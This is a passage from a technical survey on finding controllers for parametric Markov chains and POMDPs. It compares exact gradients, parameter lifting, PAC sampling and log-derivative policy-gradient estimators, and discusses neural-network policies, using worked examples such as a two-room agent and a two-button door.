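The position of the optima also explains the ranking of the three remedies. Projection lets a parameter reach the region's boundary and stay there, while a barrier pushes it away from the boundary, where it should end up. With a learning rate of 0.1, some steps jumped over the barrier, and the search ended with an instantiation outside the region. The logistic method never leaves the region but approaches its boundary slowly. To bring p to 0.99, the unrestricted number has to reach 4.6. Starting from 0, sign-only momentum gets there in 11 updates because its steps grow, while Adam moves by about 0.1 per update and needs at least 46. This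 may be why, compared with projection, the logistic method was only slightly slower with sign-only momentum but often orders of magnitude slower with Adam.

These findings may not carry over to problems with few optima at the bounds. Even where many optima lie there, the search is not trivial, because the best bound for one parameter can depend on the values of the others. For some parameters, the designer can determine the best bound in advance. If, throughout the region, increasing p shifts probability towards the better successor in every state where p occurs, every state's contribution to the derivative has the same sign. The expected reward is then monotonic in p, and the designer can fix p at its best bound without any search. Heck and colleagues point to a check by Spel, Junges and Katoen that uses the graph of the chain to look for such parameters. They suggest running it before gradient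 descent and expect it could help on samplerocks, the model where QCQP outperformed gradient descent.

### What success and failure mean

Once the search returns an instantiation, the guarantee depends only on the final model check. The experiments used floating-point arithmetic, which leaves a small risk of rounding errors when a value lies very close to the bound, but Storm can repeat the calculation with exact fractions. The result holds only for the modelled environment, so a controller meant for several environments needs a check against each.

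A failed search proves nothing, as a small example shows. An agent without memory faces a door with two buttons and has to press a button twice. If it presses left both times, the door always opens. If it presses right both times, the door opens with probability 0.8, and if it presses each button once, the door stays shut. When the agent presses left with probability p each time, the door opens with probability

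p² + 0.8 · (1 − p)².

This function has its minimum at p = 4/9 and rises towards both ends. Suppose p has to stay between 0.01 and 0.99 and the door must open with probability at least 0.9. A search that starts above 4/9 ends at p = 0.99, where the door opens with probability 0.98. One that starts at 0.4 moves down to p = 0.01, where the probability is only 0.78 and no small allowed change to p improves it.

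With one door, a random restart has a better than even chance of landing on the right side. If the agent has to pass 20 such doors in a row, each with its own parameter, and the specification requires the better solution at every door, the chance of landing on the right side for all 20 parameters is about eight in a million. The standard starting point just above 0.5 happens to be on the right side here, but this isn't guaranteed in other models.

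There is probably no clever search that avoids this problem in general. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, determined how hard the feasibility problem is. They relate it to the existential theory of the reals (ETR), which consists of the true statements of the form "there are real numbers for which these polynomial equations and inequalities hold". For the two rooms and the limit of 3 steps, the statement would be that there are numbers p, x₁ and x₂ such that

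- x₁ = 1 + (1 − p) · x₁ and x₂ = 1 + p · x₂,
- 0.1 ≤ p ≤ 0.9, and
- (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ 3.

Any feasibility problem for a pMC can be translated into such a statement. A problem is in the complexity class ETR if it can be translated efficiently into a statement of this kind. A problem in ETR is ETR-complete if every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. Junges and colleagues prove that finding parameter values for which a reachability probability is at least, or at most, a given threshold is ETR-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as determining whether a polynomial in many variables has a root.

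The reverse translation, from polynomials to Markov chains, is possible because the probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities, and the probability of reaching a target is a sum over paths. For example, a chain with two parameters and two paths to the target yields the polynomial x · y + 1 − x. The hardness result holds even for very simple pMCs, whose transitions are labelled with constants or expressions of the form x and 1 − x, whether or not the instantiations have to be graph-preserving.

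ETR-complete problems are at least as hard as those in the class NP, for which nobody has a method that is fast in every case. An algorithm can solve them with a reasonable amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time. Searching for a controller with fixed memory is equivalent to searching for parameter values, so the same limits apply.

The difficulty comes from the number of parameters. Winkler, Junges and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* that the problem for pMCs is solvable in polynomial time for any fixed number of parameters. But the closed form grows exponentially with that number, so this result is of little help when there are hundreds of parameters. They also prove that the problem with strict thresholds (more than, or less than) is NP-hard when the number of parameters is not fixed.

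In a simple pMC, it is easy to check whether some choice of parameters strictly between 0 and 1 makes the chain reach the goal with probability exactly 1, or a danger with probability exactly 0. All such choices are graph-preserving and give the same answer, so one check with every parameter at 1/2 is enough. If parameters may also be 0 or 1, each one can remove transitions in two ways or leave them all in place, which gives up to 3ⁿ different graphs for n parameters. Junges and colleagues show that both questions are then NP-complete. A designer faces this harder problem when trying to rule out a danger completely by giving some actions probability zero.

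### Proofs about whole regions

Parameter lifting can prove that all controllers in a region are good enough, or that none are. It simplifies the problem in a way that can only make the bounds looser. To test whether every instantiation in a region keeps the expected cost below a limit, it proceeds as follows:

1. Give every state its own copy of each parameter, so that states no longer have to agree on a value.
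2. Let each state choose the values of its copies within the region so as to make the cost as high as possible. In the standard method, only the ends of each interval need to be considered, because the transition probabilities depend on each parameter in a monotonic way.
3. Solve the resulting MDP, in which an adversary picks the ends of the intervals. Its highest expected cost is an upper bound for all instantiations in the region.
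4. If this bound is below the limit, the whole region meets the requirement. If even the lowest expected cost is above the limit, no instantiation does. If neither holds, split the region into smaller boxes and start again with each of them.

In the two-room example, p ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 and the limit is 3 steps. Room 1 is slowest at p = 0.3 and room 2 at p = 0.7, and each then takes 3.33 steps. The average of these two worst cases is above the limit, although no single p in the interval gives an average above 2.4 steps. The method therefore splits the interval at 0.5. In the lower half, room 1 still takes up to 3.33 steps, but room 2 takes at most 2, so the average is at most 2.67, which is below the limit. The upper half is symmetric, so two boxes are enough to prove the requirement for the whole interval.

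The method can also prove that a search could not have succeeded. When p is between 0.8 and 0.9, the lowest number of steps is 1.11 for room 1, at p = 0.9, and 5 for room 2, at p = 0.8. A controller can't use both values of p at once, but even combining these two minimums gives an average of 3.06 steps, so no controller in the interval meets the limit.

The simplification removes the rule that made controllers realizable, which is that states that look alike share their parameters. The loss is greatest when one parameter occurs in many states. Smaller boxes bring the copies of each parameter closer together, but halving the interval of each of n parameters produces 2ⁿ boxes, or about a million for 20 parameters.

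Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, reduce the number of boxes by rewriting the chain before simplifying it. In their running example, a run reaches the target with probability p · (1 − p) · q, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum is 17.5%, and the task is to prove that the probability stays below 20%. Ordinary lifting lets one state use p = 0.6 and the next use p = 0.3, which gives a bound of 0.6 · 0.7 · 0.7, or 29.4%, so it needs at least six boxes. If a single transition with probability p · (1 − p) replaces the first two, both factors must use the same p. Their product is then at most 0.25, so the bound is 0.25 · 0.7, or 17.5%, and one box is enough.

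Their "big-step" transformation does this systematically. It looks for acyclic parts of the chain where the same parameter occurs several times and replaces them with direct transitions to their exits. It also groups transitions that share a factor, so that one choice comes first and the fixed probabilities follow.

Another of their examples shows how the order of steps in a model can improve the bound. A commuter takes the bike with probability p and otherwise the bus, regardless of the wind. The bus is on time 40% of the time, and the bike is on time only if the wind is right, which it is half the time. If the wind comes first in the model, lifting allows a different p for each wind direction. In the worst case, the commuter cycles only against the wind, so the lower bound on the probability of arriving on time is 20%. If the choice of vehicle comes first, there is only one p, and the bound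 is the correct 40%.

The merged transitions carry polynomials such as p · (1 − p), which standard parameter lifting cannot handle because they both rise and fall as p increases. The generalized version therefore uses interval Markov chains, which give every transition a range of possible probabilities. It also allows regions that are not graph-preserving, so a proof can cover controllers that never take some action. Parameters can also be restricted to 0 or 1. In one test, 16 such parameters described the layout of a power management controller, and two continuous ones described how packets arrive. The method used 128 boxes to cover all 65,536 layouts in 0.62 seconds, while analysing the layouts one by one took almost 12 minutes.

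The 2025 experiments also used lifting to check how close gradient descent came to the best possible value. Heck and colleagues ran gradient descent until at least ten searches had converged, kept the best value, and set a threshold between 0.00001 and 0.1 beyond it. They then used lifting to try to prove that no instantiation in the region crosses the threshold. If the proof succeeds, no controller in the region is better than the one gradient descent found by more than that margin. On a version of the nrp protocol with 100 parameters, generalized lifting with the big-step transformation completed the proof in two seconds, using a single box. Without the transformation, it reached the one-hour time limit on a version with five parameters.

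Such results depend heavily on the model's structure. The transformation also helped a great deal on a refuel model with 34 parameters, but on a circuit model with only two, it made some proofs much faster and others slower. The experiments included only models that at least one version of the method could solve within an hour, so they do not show how often both fail. The intervals also add time, as generalized lifting without the transformation took 1.46 times as long as the standard method on average. A model with 100 parameters is still far smaller than the medium maze, which has 2,624. Lifting also works well only if each transition depends on few parameters in a simple way, which is not the case when the parameters are network weights.

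### Weaker guarantees from random samples

Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, avoid symbolic analysis of the region and accept a statistical guarantee instead. They draw random instantiations from the region, model-check each one, and fit a simple polynomial to the results. A linear program chooses the coefficients so that the largest error on the sample, λ, is as small as possible. The polynomial is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). With confidence 1 − η, it differs from the true value by at most λ everywhere in the region except for a fraction ε of its volume. This requires at least

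(2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + m)

samples, where m is the number of coefficients plus one.

One example is a cloud service that can repair a failed request on the spot or move it to a backup machine. The two parameters are how reliably the service admits requests and the chance that a repair works. With ε and η both at 5%, a linear approximation of the probability of recovery needs 280 samples and has a margin of 0.082. A quadratic one needs 400 samples and has a margin of 0.040.

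The simplest approximation is a constant equal to the highest value in the sample. It needs only 200 sampled points, regardless of the number of parameters. In the cloud example, the highest probability in one sample was 0.856. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of the region has a higher probability. The true maximum is 0.859, at a corner of the region, so the exceptions include the optimum. This difference is harmless here, but it may not be with many parameters. If a failure occurs only when each of 20 parameters is in the upper half of its interval, the dangerous part is about a millionth of the region. A sample of 200 points will almost certainly miss it without violating the guarantee.

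The guarantee applies to a point drawn at random from the region, but an optimizer searches for unusual points. Chi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not imply that the approximation is accurate at the optimum. A designer who finds a controller by searching the polynomial therefore still needs to model-check it.

The search uses an algorithm called DIRECT, which needs no gradients. It evaluates the centre of a box, cuts the box into thirds, and continues with the boxes that could still contain the optimum, given their size and the value at their centre. If the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance, the best value found is within L · d of the optimum, where d is the largest distance from the centre of any remaining box to its corners. A failed gradient search gives no such bound. If DIRECT searches the polynomial instead, L bounds the polynomial's rate of change,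 the bound on the error grows by 2λ, and it holds only if the polynomial is accurate at both the true optimum and the point found.

The bound is hard to use in practice. Samples can only show that L is at least some number, so an upper limit on L has to come from a separate analysis of the model. The bound also requires small boxes everywhere. Cutting each side of a 20-parameter region into thirds produces about 3.5 billion boxes, so this approach can't replace gradient descent when there are thousands of parameters.

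Chi and colleagues tested DIRECT on 2,997 problems, with a ten-minute limit for each. Sampling with a constant approximation solved 1,979, standard DIRECT solved 1,380, and the best DIRECT variant solved 1,516. On the 1,339 problems that both sampling and standard DIRECT solved, DIRECT found a better value for 1,127 and a worse one for 59. Most differences were small, and only 74 of the improvements exceeded the margin λ. The experiment did not compare either method with gradient descent, and the true optima were unknown.

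For learned agents, the sampling approach's most useful feature is that it can work without the transition matrix. Chi and colleagues show that simulation can replace the model checker at each sampled instantiation. The error margins and error rates of the two stages then add up. In the cloud example, simulation raised the margin of the quadratic approximation from 0.040 to 0.076. The number of runs grows quickly with the desired precision. By their formula, estimating one probability to within 0.01 with an error rate of 5% takes about 18,400 runs, so the 400 instantiations of the quadratic approximation would need more than seven million.

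## Is this the same gradient that reinforcement learning uses?

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long used simulated runs to estimate gradients as well as probabilities. They estimate the policy gradient, which is the derivative of a policy's expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters. If the parameters of a pMC are the probabilities in a controller, solving the linear equations gives this same gradient exactly. Multiplying the matrices in a different order shows the connection, and the exact method then needs much less computation.

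### Two linear systems for any number of parameters

Let e be the vector of start probabilities, which for the two rooms has the entries 1/2 and 1/2. The expected reward of the whole chain is

J = eᵀx = eᵀ(I − A)⁻¹b,

where ᵀ turns columns into rows. If the rewards in b do not depend on the parameters, the derivative with respect to any one parameter is

∂J = eᵀ(I − A)⁻¹(∂A)x.

Heck and colleagues evaluate this product from the right: for each parameter, they compute (∂A)x and solve a new linear system. But the factor on the left, eᵀ(I − A)⁻¹, is the same for all parameters. Written as a column y, it solves

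y = e + Aᵀy.

For a single state, this means y(s) = e(s) + Σ y(s′) · P(s′, s). A run is in state s either because it starts there or because it has just arrived from some state s′, so y(s) is the expected number of visits to s. The derivative becomes

∂J = Σ y(s) · Σ ∂P(s, s′) · x(s′),

where the outer sum runs over all states s and the inner one over the successors s′. Each state contributes its expected visits, times the change in its transition probabilities, times the value of the states they lead to.

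In the two-room problem at p = 0.25, the equations for the visits are y₁ = 1/2 + 0.75 · y₁ and y₂ = 1/2 + 0.25 · y₂, so y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 2/3.

| | Expected visits | Derivative of the probability of staying | Expected steps after staying | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 2 | −1 | 4 | −8 |
| Room 2 | 2/3 | +1 | 4/3 | +0.89 |

The total is −7.11, as before. The exit contributes nothing because no steps remain after it.

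A program that works this way solves one system for x and one for y, however many parameters there are. It then computes the derivative for each parameter by adding up terms for the transitions that contain that parameter. Backpropagation in neural networks saves computation in the same way, by working backwards from the single output instead of tracing each weight's effect forwards.

Mathematicians call the system for y the adjoint system. *Fast Compute via MC Boosting* (2026) derives the identity behind it, eᵀx = yᵀb, for general linear systems. For the two rooms, the left side is the average of the expected steps from each room, (4 + 4/3)/2, and the right side is the sum of the visits, 2 + 2/3, so both equal 8/3.

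Badings and colleagues give a formula for the gradient that contains the factor eᵀ(I − A)⁻¹, but they advise against computing this factor because inverting a large matrix takes a lot of computation. Instead, they solve one linear system per parameter. Solving the adjoint system gives the full gradient without inverting the matrix or solving a separate system for each parameter. On a chain with 80,000 states and 9,831 parameters, they needed 25.5 seconds to compute the expected reward and 5,650 seconds to compute all the derivatives. The adjoint system is the same size as the system for the expected reward and should take about as long to solve, so computing the full gradient by solving both should take around a minute.

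### The policy gradient theorem

For a controller without memory, the induced Markov chain moves from s to s′ with probability Σ π(a | z) · T(s′ | s, a), where z is the observation in s and only the controller's action probabilities π depend on the parameters. Inserting this into the formula for ∂J and collecting the terms for each action gives

∂J = Σ y(s) · Σ ∂π(a | z) · Q(s, a),

where the inner sum now runs over actions, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward of taking action a in state s and following the controller from then on. This is the policy gradient theorem, in the form it takes for runs that end. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, used the theorem to show that a program can estimate the gradient from experience, with an approximation in place of Q.

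In room 1, going left takes 1 step, while going right takes 1 step plus 4 more afterwards. Raising p shifts probability from right to left, so each visit contributes 1 − 5 = −4 to the derivative, and two visits contribute −8. Room 2's contribution is positive. The agent uses the same p in both rooms, so the derivative is the sum of their contributions. For a controller with memory, the choice of the next node counts as a second action.

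The formula contains no derivative of the visits y, even though changing the policy changes how often it visits each state. The values already account for this effect, because Q includes everything that happens after the action. The gradient can therefore be estimated using only runs under the current policy.

Some verification researchers already treat the two gradients as the same. Galesloot and colleagues call the exact derivative a policy gradient, and they cite both Aberdeen's thesis and Heck and colleagues for the standard gradient ascent method. The softmax function in their controllers adds one application of the chain rule. If p = 1/(1 + exp(−w)), the derivative of p with respect to w is p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 at p = 0.25. The derivative of the expected number of steps with respect to w is therefore −7.11 · 0.1875 = −1.33.

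Because the gradients are equal, they have the same weaknesses. In the two-button door example, an agent that follows the exact policy gradient from p = 0.4 ends up at the worse of the two solutions, just as the pMC search does.

### Replacing the linear systems with sampled runs

Both linear systems require the full list of states. The log-derivative estimator does without it. The expected reward is the sum, over all possible paths, of the path's probability times its reward. Differentiating a probability P gives ∂P, which equals P · ∂log P, so

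∂J = Σ P(path) · ∂log P(path) · reward(path).

The right-hand side is an average over paths, weighted by their probabilities, so a program can estimate it by simulating runs. For each run, the program multiplies the reward by the derivative of the logarithm of the run's probability, then it averages the results over all runs. The logarithm turns the product of transition probabilities along a path into a sum, so the program can compute the derivative by adding one term per transition.

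This also removes most of the need for a model of the environment. If a transition has probability 0.6 · p · q, its logarithm is log 0.6 + log p + log q, and the derivative with respect to p is 1/p. The environment's factor of 0.6, which remained in the exact calculation, is gone. Such factors do not always cancel when several actions lead to the same state, because the transition probability is then a sum. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) explains that one can instead use the probability of the action that the agent drew. The program then needs the policy's probabilities and a real or simulated environment to run the policy in.

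The drawback is that estimates from single runs are noisy. At p = 0.25, the log-derivative is 1/p = 4 for each step on which the agent goes left and −1/(1 − p) = −4/3 for each step on which it goes right. Suppose a run starts in room 1 and the agent goes right twice and then left. The log-derivatives add up to 4/3 and the run takes 3 steps, so its estimate of the derivative is +4. The true value is −7.11, so following this estimate would change p in the wrong direction. If the agent goes right nine times before it goes left, the sum is −8 and the run takes 10 steps, so the estimate is −80.

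Over all runs, the estimate has a mean of exactly −7.11 and a standard deviation of about 44. It has the correct sign in only 53% of runs. To reduce the standard error to 10% of the true value, a program has to average about 3,800 runs, and halving that error takes four times as many. The exact method solves two small linear systems for the same problem.

Noise also matters near an optimum. At p = 0.5 the true derivative is 0, but the estimate from a single run still has a standard deviation of about 17. A search with a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of runs will therefore keep moving around the optimum instead of settling there.

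### Ways to reduce the noise

One remedy is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from each run's reward before multiplying it by the log-derivative. This doesn't change the mean, because the log-derivative averages zero over all runs. The probabilities of all paths add up to 1 for every p, so their derivatives add up to 0. Subtracting the average of 2.67 steps reduces the standard deviation from 44 to 37. The best constant here is 9, because the runs that contribute most to the noise are much longer than average.

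Another remedy, which Baxter and Bartlett credit to Ronald Williams, is to multiply each transition's log-derivative only by the rewards that come after it. A choice cannot affect rewards the agent has already collected, so including them only adds noise. Practitioners call the sum of the later rewards the reward-to-go.

The two remedies also work together. The baseline may differ from state to state, and a natural choice is the expected reward from the current state. The agent does not need to observe this state. A simulator tracks which room the agent is in, and training can use this information even though the finished controller cannot.

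| What multiplies each log-derivative (p = 0.25) | Standard deviation of one run | Runs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All steps of the run | 44 | 3,800 |
| All steps minus 2.67, the average | 37 | 2,650 |
| All steps minus 9, the best constant | 28 | 1,520 |
| Steps after the transition | 27 | 1,470 |
| Steps from the transition on, minus the room's average | 20 | 760 |
| Exact expected steps after the transition | 16 | 510 |

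The last two rows assume that the expected steps from each room are already known. In a large model they aren't, so a program learns an approximation from the runs. Methods that do this are called actor-critic methods; the policy is the actor and the approximate value function is the critic. An inaccurate critic used as a baseline removes less noise but leaves the mean of the gradient estimate correct. If the critic replaces the sampled rewards, its errors shift that mean, so the search follows a slightly wrong gradient however many runs it averages.

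Even with a perfect critic, the standard deviation is still 16, because where a run starts and how often it visits each room are still random. The exact method removes this noise by using the expected visits y instead of sampled visits.

### Earlier work on simulated gradients

The estimator predates its use in reinforcement learning. Baxter and Bartlett trace it to 1960s work on independent random draws. Peter Glynn and others extended it to Markov chains starting in the 1980s, and Williams independently derived it for agents in episodic POMDPs. He named the method REINFORCE in his 1992 paper.

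*Simulation-Based Optimization of Markov Reward Processes* (Marbach and Tsitsiklis, 1998; journal version 2001) covers Markov chains with parameters in general, whether or not the parameters belong to a policy. Its models are pMCs under another name. Marbach and Tsitsiklis assume that each transition is either impossible for all parameter values or has at least some fixed minimum probability, which is a stricter version of the graph-preserving condition. Their algorithm stores about twice as many numbers as there are parameters, regardless of the number of states, and they prove that under suitable conditions the gradient converges to zero with probability 1.

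However, they maximize the average reward per step of a system that runs forever, rather than the total reward of a run that ends. The two objectives can rank policies differently. Suppose the agent in the two-room problem returns to a random room as soon as it gets out, and every step costs 1. The average cost per step is then 1 for every p between 0 and 1, so its derivative is zero and can't be used to choose p = 0.5 over p = 0.01. A designer would have to reward each exit instead. The long-run number of exits per step is 1 divided by the expected number of steps per exit, which is highest at p = 0.5.

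Marbach and Tsitsiklis write the gradient of the average reward in a familiar form, as the long-run share of time in each state, times the derivatives of its transition probabilities, times the value of the successors. Total reward grows without limit in a system that never stops, so they measure a state's value by adding up how much each reward exceeds the average until the system next returns to a chosen state.

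Their algorithm uses these returns to divide one endless run into independent pieces. Baxter and Bartlett point out that in a large model, the system may rarely return to the chosen state, and the intervals between returns can grow longer as the policy improves. They add that in a POMDP, the agent may not be able to tell that it has returned. Their own algorithm, GPOMDP, needs no such state. It keeps a running sum of log-derivatives and multiplies the old sum by a number β slightly below 1 at every step, so the influence of earlier choices fades.

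Fading introduces a systematic error because some choices have effects long afterwards. According to *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver, 2001), this error is proportional to 1 − β and to how long the starting state influences the chain, while the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − β)². Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the systematic error ten times smaller and the variance a hundred times larger. Runs that end avoid this problem, since the program can reset the sum at the end of each run without access to the hidden state.

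Baxter and Bartlett also give an exact formula for the gradient of the average reward, which requires solving only two linear systems for any number of parameters. They saw little use for it in MDPs, arguing that if a model is small enough for the formula, it is small enough to find the optimal policy directly. But they add in a footnote that the formula may still be useful for POMDPs, where no such direct method is tractable. Twenty years later, Heck and colleagues used exact gradients for POMDPs, but with the slower formula.

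### The log-derivative estimator for parametric Markov chains

In October 2026, Gall and colleagues brought the estimator to pMC synthesis. They consider chains that end in one of several output states, each with its own reward, and look for parameters that maximize the expected reward. Their algorithm simulates one run as follows:

1. Start in the initial state with a list of zeros, one for each parameter.
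2. Draw the next state according to the current transition probabilities.
3. Add the derivatives of the logarithm of that transition's probability to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the run reaches an output state.
5. Multiply the list by the reward of that output state.

The average over many runs estimates the gradient. The algorithm needs only the probabilities of the transitions it encounters, and the derivatives of those probabilities. It doesn't need a list of all states or a linear solver.

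Gall and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its mean is the true gradient, under three conditions. The first is that any transition with probability zero also has derivative zero. This excludes p = 0 in the two-room problem, where the agent never leaves room 1, although its probability of leaving on the next step has derivative 1. Simulated runs at p = 0 therefore can't show the effect of a slightly larger p. The second condition is that runs end with probability 1. The third is a regularity condition that lets one exchange differentiation with the sum over paths, and Gall and colleagues note that it holds if the expected length of a run is also bounded.

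For a finite pMC in which every state can reach an output state, these conditions add little to what the exact method already requires. In infinite chains, they need a separate argument. For example, a fair random walk on the whole numbers that starts at 1 and stops at 0 ends with probability 1, but its expected length is infinite.

For finite chains, the algorithm is not new. Besides their main algorithm, Baxter and Bartlett describe an older one for runs from a start state to a goal state, which multiplies the same sum of log-derivatives by the reward. Gall and colleagues distinguish their work from earlier papers on systems that run forever, which is accurate for the main algorithms of Marbach and Tsitsiklis and of Baxter and Bartlett. Gall and colleagues add a proof for much more general state spaces and experiments on pMC synthesis.

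The general proof covers chains whose states include real numbers, such as waiting times. Such a chain has no finite matrix, and each outcome may have probability zero, so the formula uses densities instead of probabilities. For instance, if the waiting time t has the density p · exp(−pt), the derivative of the logarithm is 1/p − t. Waits longer than the average, 1/p, get a negative weight because they become rarer as p rises.

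Gall and colleagues tested two chains of this kind, one with a single parameter and one with two. With 10,000 runs per update and 1,000 updates, the search converged in both cases to the best possible reward, which they knew from exact formulas they had derived by hand. The tests confirm that the method works where no matrix exists, but only for problems simple enough to solve on paper.

### How much faster is sampling?

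The other experiments used randomly generated finite pMCs. To measure accuracy, Gall and colleagues compared the estimated gradient with the exact one. With 100,000 runs, the average cosine similarity was 0.998, where 1 means that the two gradients point in the same direction. The length of the difference between them averaged 5% of the exact gradient's length. On a separate set of models with 100 parameters and up to about 260,000 states, this error was 1.3% with a million runs.

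Increasing the number of runs from 10 to a million increased the computing time less than a hundredfold, because the program computes the derivative of each transition only once and then stores it. An alternative sampler, which chose each successor with equal probability and corrected for this afterwards, was slightly more accurate with very few runs, but its accuracy soon stopped improving as the number of runs grew.

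In the main test of synthesis, each method had 100 seconds to tune 100 models, each with 5,000 states and 100 parameters. Sampling clearly outperformed the exact solvers, which completed very few updates in that time. Using only 10 or 100 runs per update gave the fastest early progress, but larger samples ended up closer to the optimum.

Ten runs are enough to make progress, even though the noise in each update is larger than the gradient. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so if 100,000 runs leave an error of 5%, 100 runs leave an error of about 160%. But the noise points in a different direction each time and largely cancels over hundreds of updates, while the gradient keeps moving the parameters the same way.

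The update rule also mattered. The standard versions of AdaGrad, Adam and AdamW soon moved parameters outside their allowed intervals, which ended the search. Versions that moved such parameters back to the nearest bound worked well with both exact and sampled gradients. This agrees with Heck and colleagues' earlier finding that such projection works best. However, Gall and colleagues did not report results for sign-only momentum, the best rule in those earlier experiments. That rule might have helped the exact solvers more than the sampler, since a noisy estimate often has the wrong sign.

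More importantly, the exact solvers may not have used the best available formula. Gall and colleagues wrote their own C++ versions of these solvers instead of running Storm, so that all methods would share the same data structures. They describe the exact method with the equation that requires solving one linear system per parameter, and never mention the form that requires only two systems. If their program follows that equation, it solved 101 systems instead of two for each exact gradient in the main test.

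How much this slowed the exact methods depends on the solver. One of the two solvers in Gall and colleagues' test factorizes the matrix, which is the slowest step, and can then reuse the result for every parameter. In Badings and colleagues' test on a grid world that also had 5,000 states and 100 parameters, computing the expected reward took 1.4 seconds and computing all the derivatives took 4.2 seconds, which suggests that two full solves would have halved the total time. The other solver approaches the solution step by step and has to start again for each new system, so solving only two systems could be up to 50 times faster. With thousands of parameters, the savings would be large for both solvers.

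The experiments therefore do not show how sampling compares with the best exact method on models of this size. They also do not separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more states, because every model in the test with a growing number of parameters had ten times as many states as parameters.

Exact methods could handle all of the finite models. Gall and colleagues could measure the accuracy of their estimates only because an exact solver had computed the true gradient, and Badings and colleagues had already solved a chain with about five times as many states as the largest of these models. The case for sampling on much larger models rests on the argument that the time needed to simulate one run depends on its length, not on the number of states. Even in an environment with a trillion states, a run takes little time to simulate if the agent finishes its task in 50 steps.

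The same argument shows where sampling does badly. Suppose an agent must pass 20 checkpoints in a row, each with probability 1/2, and returns to the start whenever it fails. The chain has only 20 states besides the target, so an exact solver finishes at once, but a single sampled run takes about 2.1 million steps on average. Randomly generated models may contain few such traps, but controllers for mazes and protocols can easily run into them early in the search, when their parameters are still poor. Gall and colleagues did not test the POMDP models that Heck and colleagues used, so it is unclear how well the sampler would do on them.

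A search that relies only on sampling also gives a less certain result. In the finite experiments, Gall and colleagues solved the linear equations after each update to evaluate the new parameters exactly, and they left this step out of the timing. This evaluation needed the matrix, although the sampler did not. Without a matrix, a designer can only estimate the final controller's expected reward from further runs, so the result has a margin of error and a confidence level, whereas a model checker would give an exact answer.

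## What changes when the parameters are network weights?

A neural policy turns each observation into action probabilities, and those probabilities determine the induced Markov chain. The weights affect the expected reward only through these probabilities, so the chain rule gives the exact gradient with respect to the weights. Closed forms and proofs about parameter regions are harder to extend to weights, and a search over weights can get stuck where a search over probabilities would not.

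### From action probabilities to weights

Let π(a | z) be the probability of action a under observation z, and let w be any weight of the network. Then

∂J/∂w = Σ ∂J/∂π(a | z) · ∂π(a | z)/∂w,

where the sum runs over all observations and actions. The first factor comes from the model, through the two linear systems for the expected visits and the expected rewards. The second comes from the network alone, and the full table of such derivatives is the network's Jacobian. In the two-room problem with p = σ(w), where σ(w) = 1/(1 + exp(−w)), the Jacobian is just the factor p(1 − p) that turned −7.11 into −1.33 at p = 0.25.

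Galesloot and colleagues write out the Jacobian of a softmax layer for any number of actions. Raising the score of action a increases its probability at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and decreases the probability of every other action b at the rate π(a)π(b).

A program can avoid storing the whole Jacobian by feeding the derivatives ∂J/∂π(a | z) into backpropagation, which adds up the results for each weight. This takes one forward and one backward pass per observation. For a network with a million weights in a POMDP with 60,000 states and 1,000 observations, an exact gradient requires solving two linear systems with 60,000 unknowns each and making 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes through the network. The number of states, rather than the number of weights, therefore rules out exact gradients for large agents.

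The network can also control a finite memory. In *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (2025), the controller has a fixed set of memory nodes, but parameterized functions compute the probabilities of its actions and of its next node. The induced chain stays finite, so the exact gradient can still be computed in principle. One of the paper's three algorithms estimates the gradient by sampling instead.

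### One weight, many decisions

A network uses the same weights for every observation, so it cannot always set its action probabilities independently. Suppose an agent sees a lamp that shows the number 1 or 2, and its network multiplies this number by a single weight w. The agent then goes left with probability σ(w) when the lamp shows 1 and σ(2w) when it shows 2. Setting the first probability to 0.70 requires w = 0.847, which makes the second 0.845. A pMC tool that treats the two probabilities as separate parameters might return 0.70 and 0.20, a pair that no value of w produces.

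This can cost a lot. Suppose that left is correct under 1, right is correct under 2, both numbers are equally likely, and the agent gets one try. Its chance of success is

½ · (σ(w) + 1 − σ(2w)).

With two separate parameters, the agent can succeed every time, but the best network with one weight (w = −1.06) succeeds 57.5% of the time.

Gradient ascent may not find that network. If w starts above 1.06, the updates keep increasing it, and the chance of success rises slowly towards 50%. This happens only because the two action probabilities share a weight. The chance of success is linear in each probability, so a search over the probabilities themselves does not get stuck this way.

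Adding a second weight b to the score under both numbers lets the agent attain any pair of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. But if the lamp can also show 3, the three scores lie on a straight line, so the agent cannot favour left when the lamp shows 1 or 3 but right when it shows 2. A large enough network with hidden layers can represent this pattern, but gradient ascent may not find the right weights.

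Sharing weights also makes networks useful, because a network can apply what it has learned from similar observations to ones that never came up in training, while a table with separate parameters for each observation learns nothing about them. But sharing also means that a designer can't simply copy a pMC tool's solution into a network. Fitting the network to the tool's probabilities gives slightly different ones, so the result needs its own model check.

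### Why region proofs do not carry over to weights

The transition probabilities of a pMC are usually low-degree polynomials in the parameters. With a softmax network, they contain exponentials of the weights, and each additional layer nests further functions inside those exponentials. The expected reward is then no longer a rational function of the parameters, so the algebraic methods for computing closed forms do not apply. A model checker can still evaluate any single choice of weights, because it uses only the resulting probabilities.

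Parameter lifting, which bounds a whole region by allowing the parameter values to differ from state to state, depends more heavily on simple transitions. Even the generalized version by Heck and colleagues, which needs only the range of each transition probability over the region, assumes those probabilities are polynomials. One could in principle compute such ranges for a network's outputs too, but nearly every state depends on the same weights, and lifting ignores this dependence.

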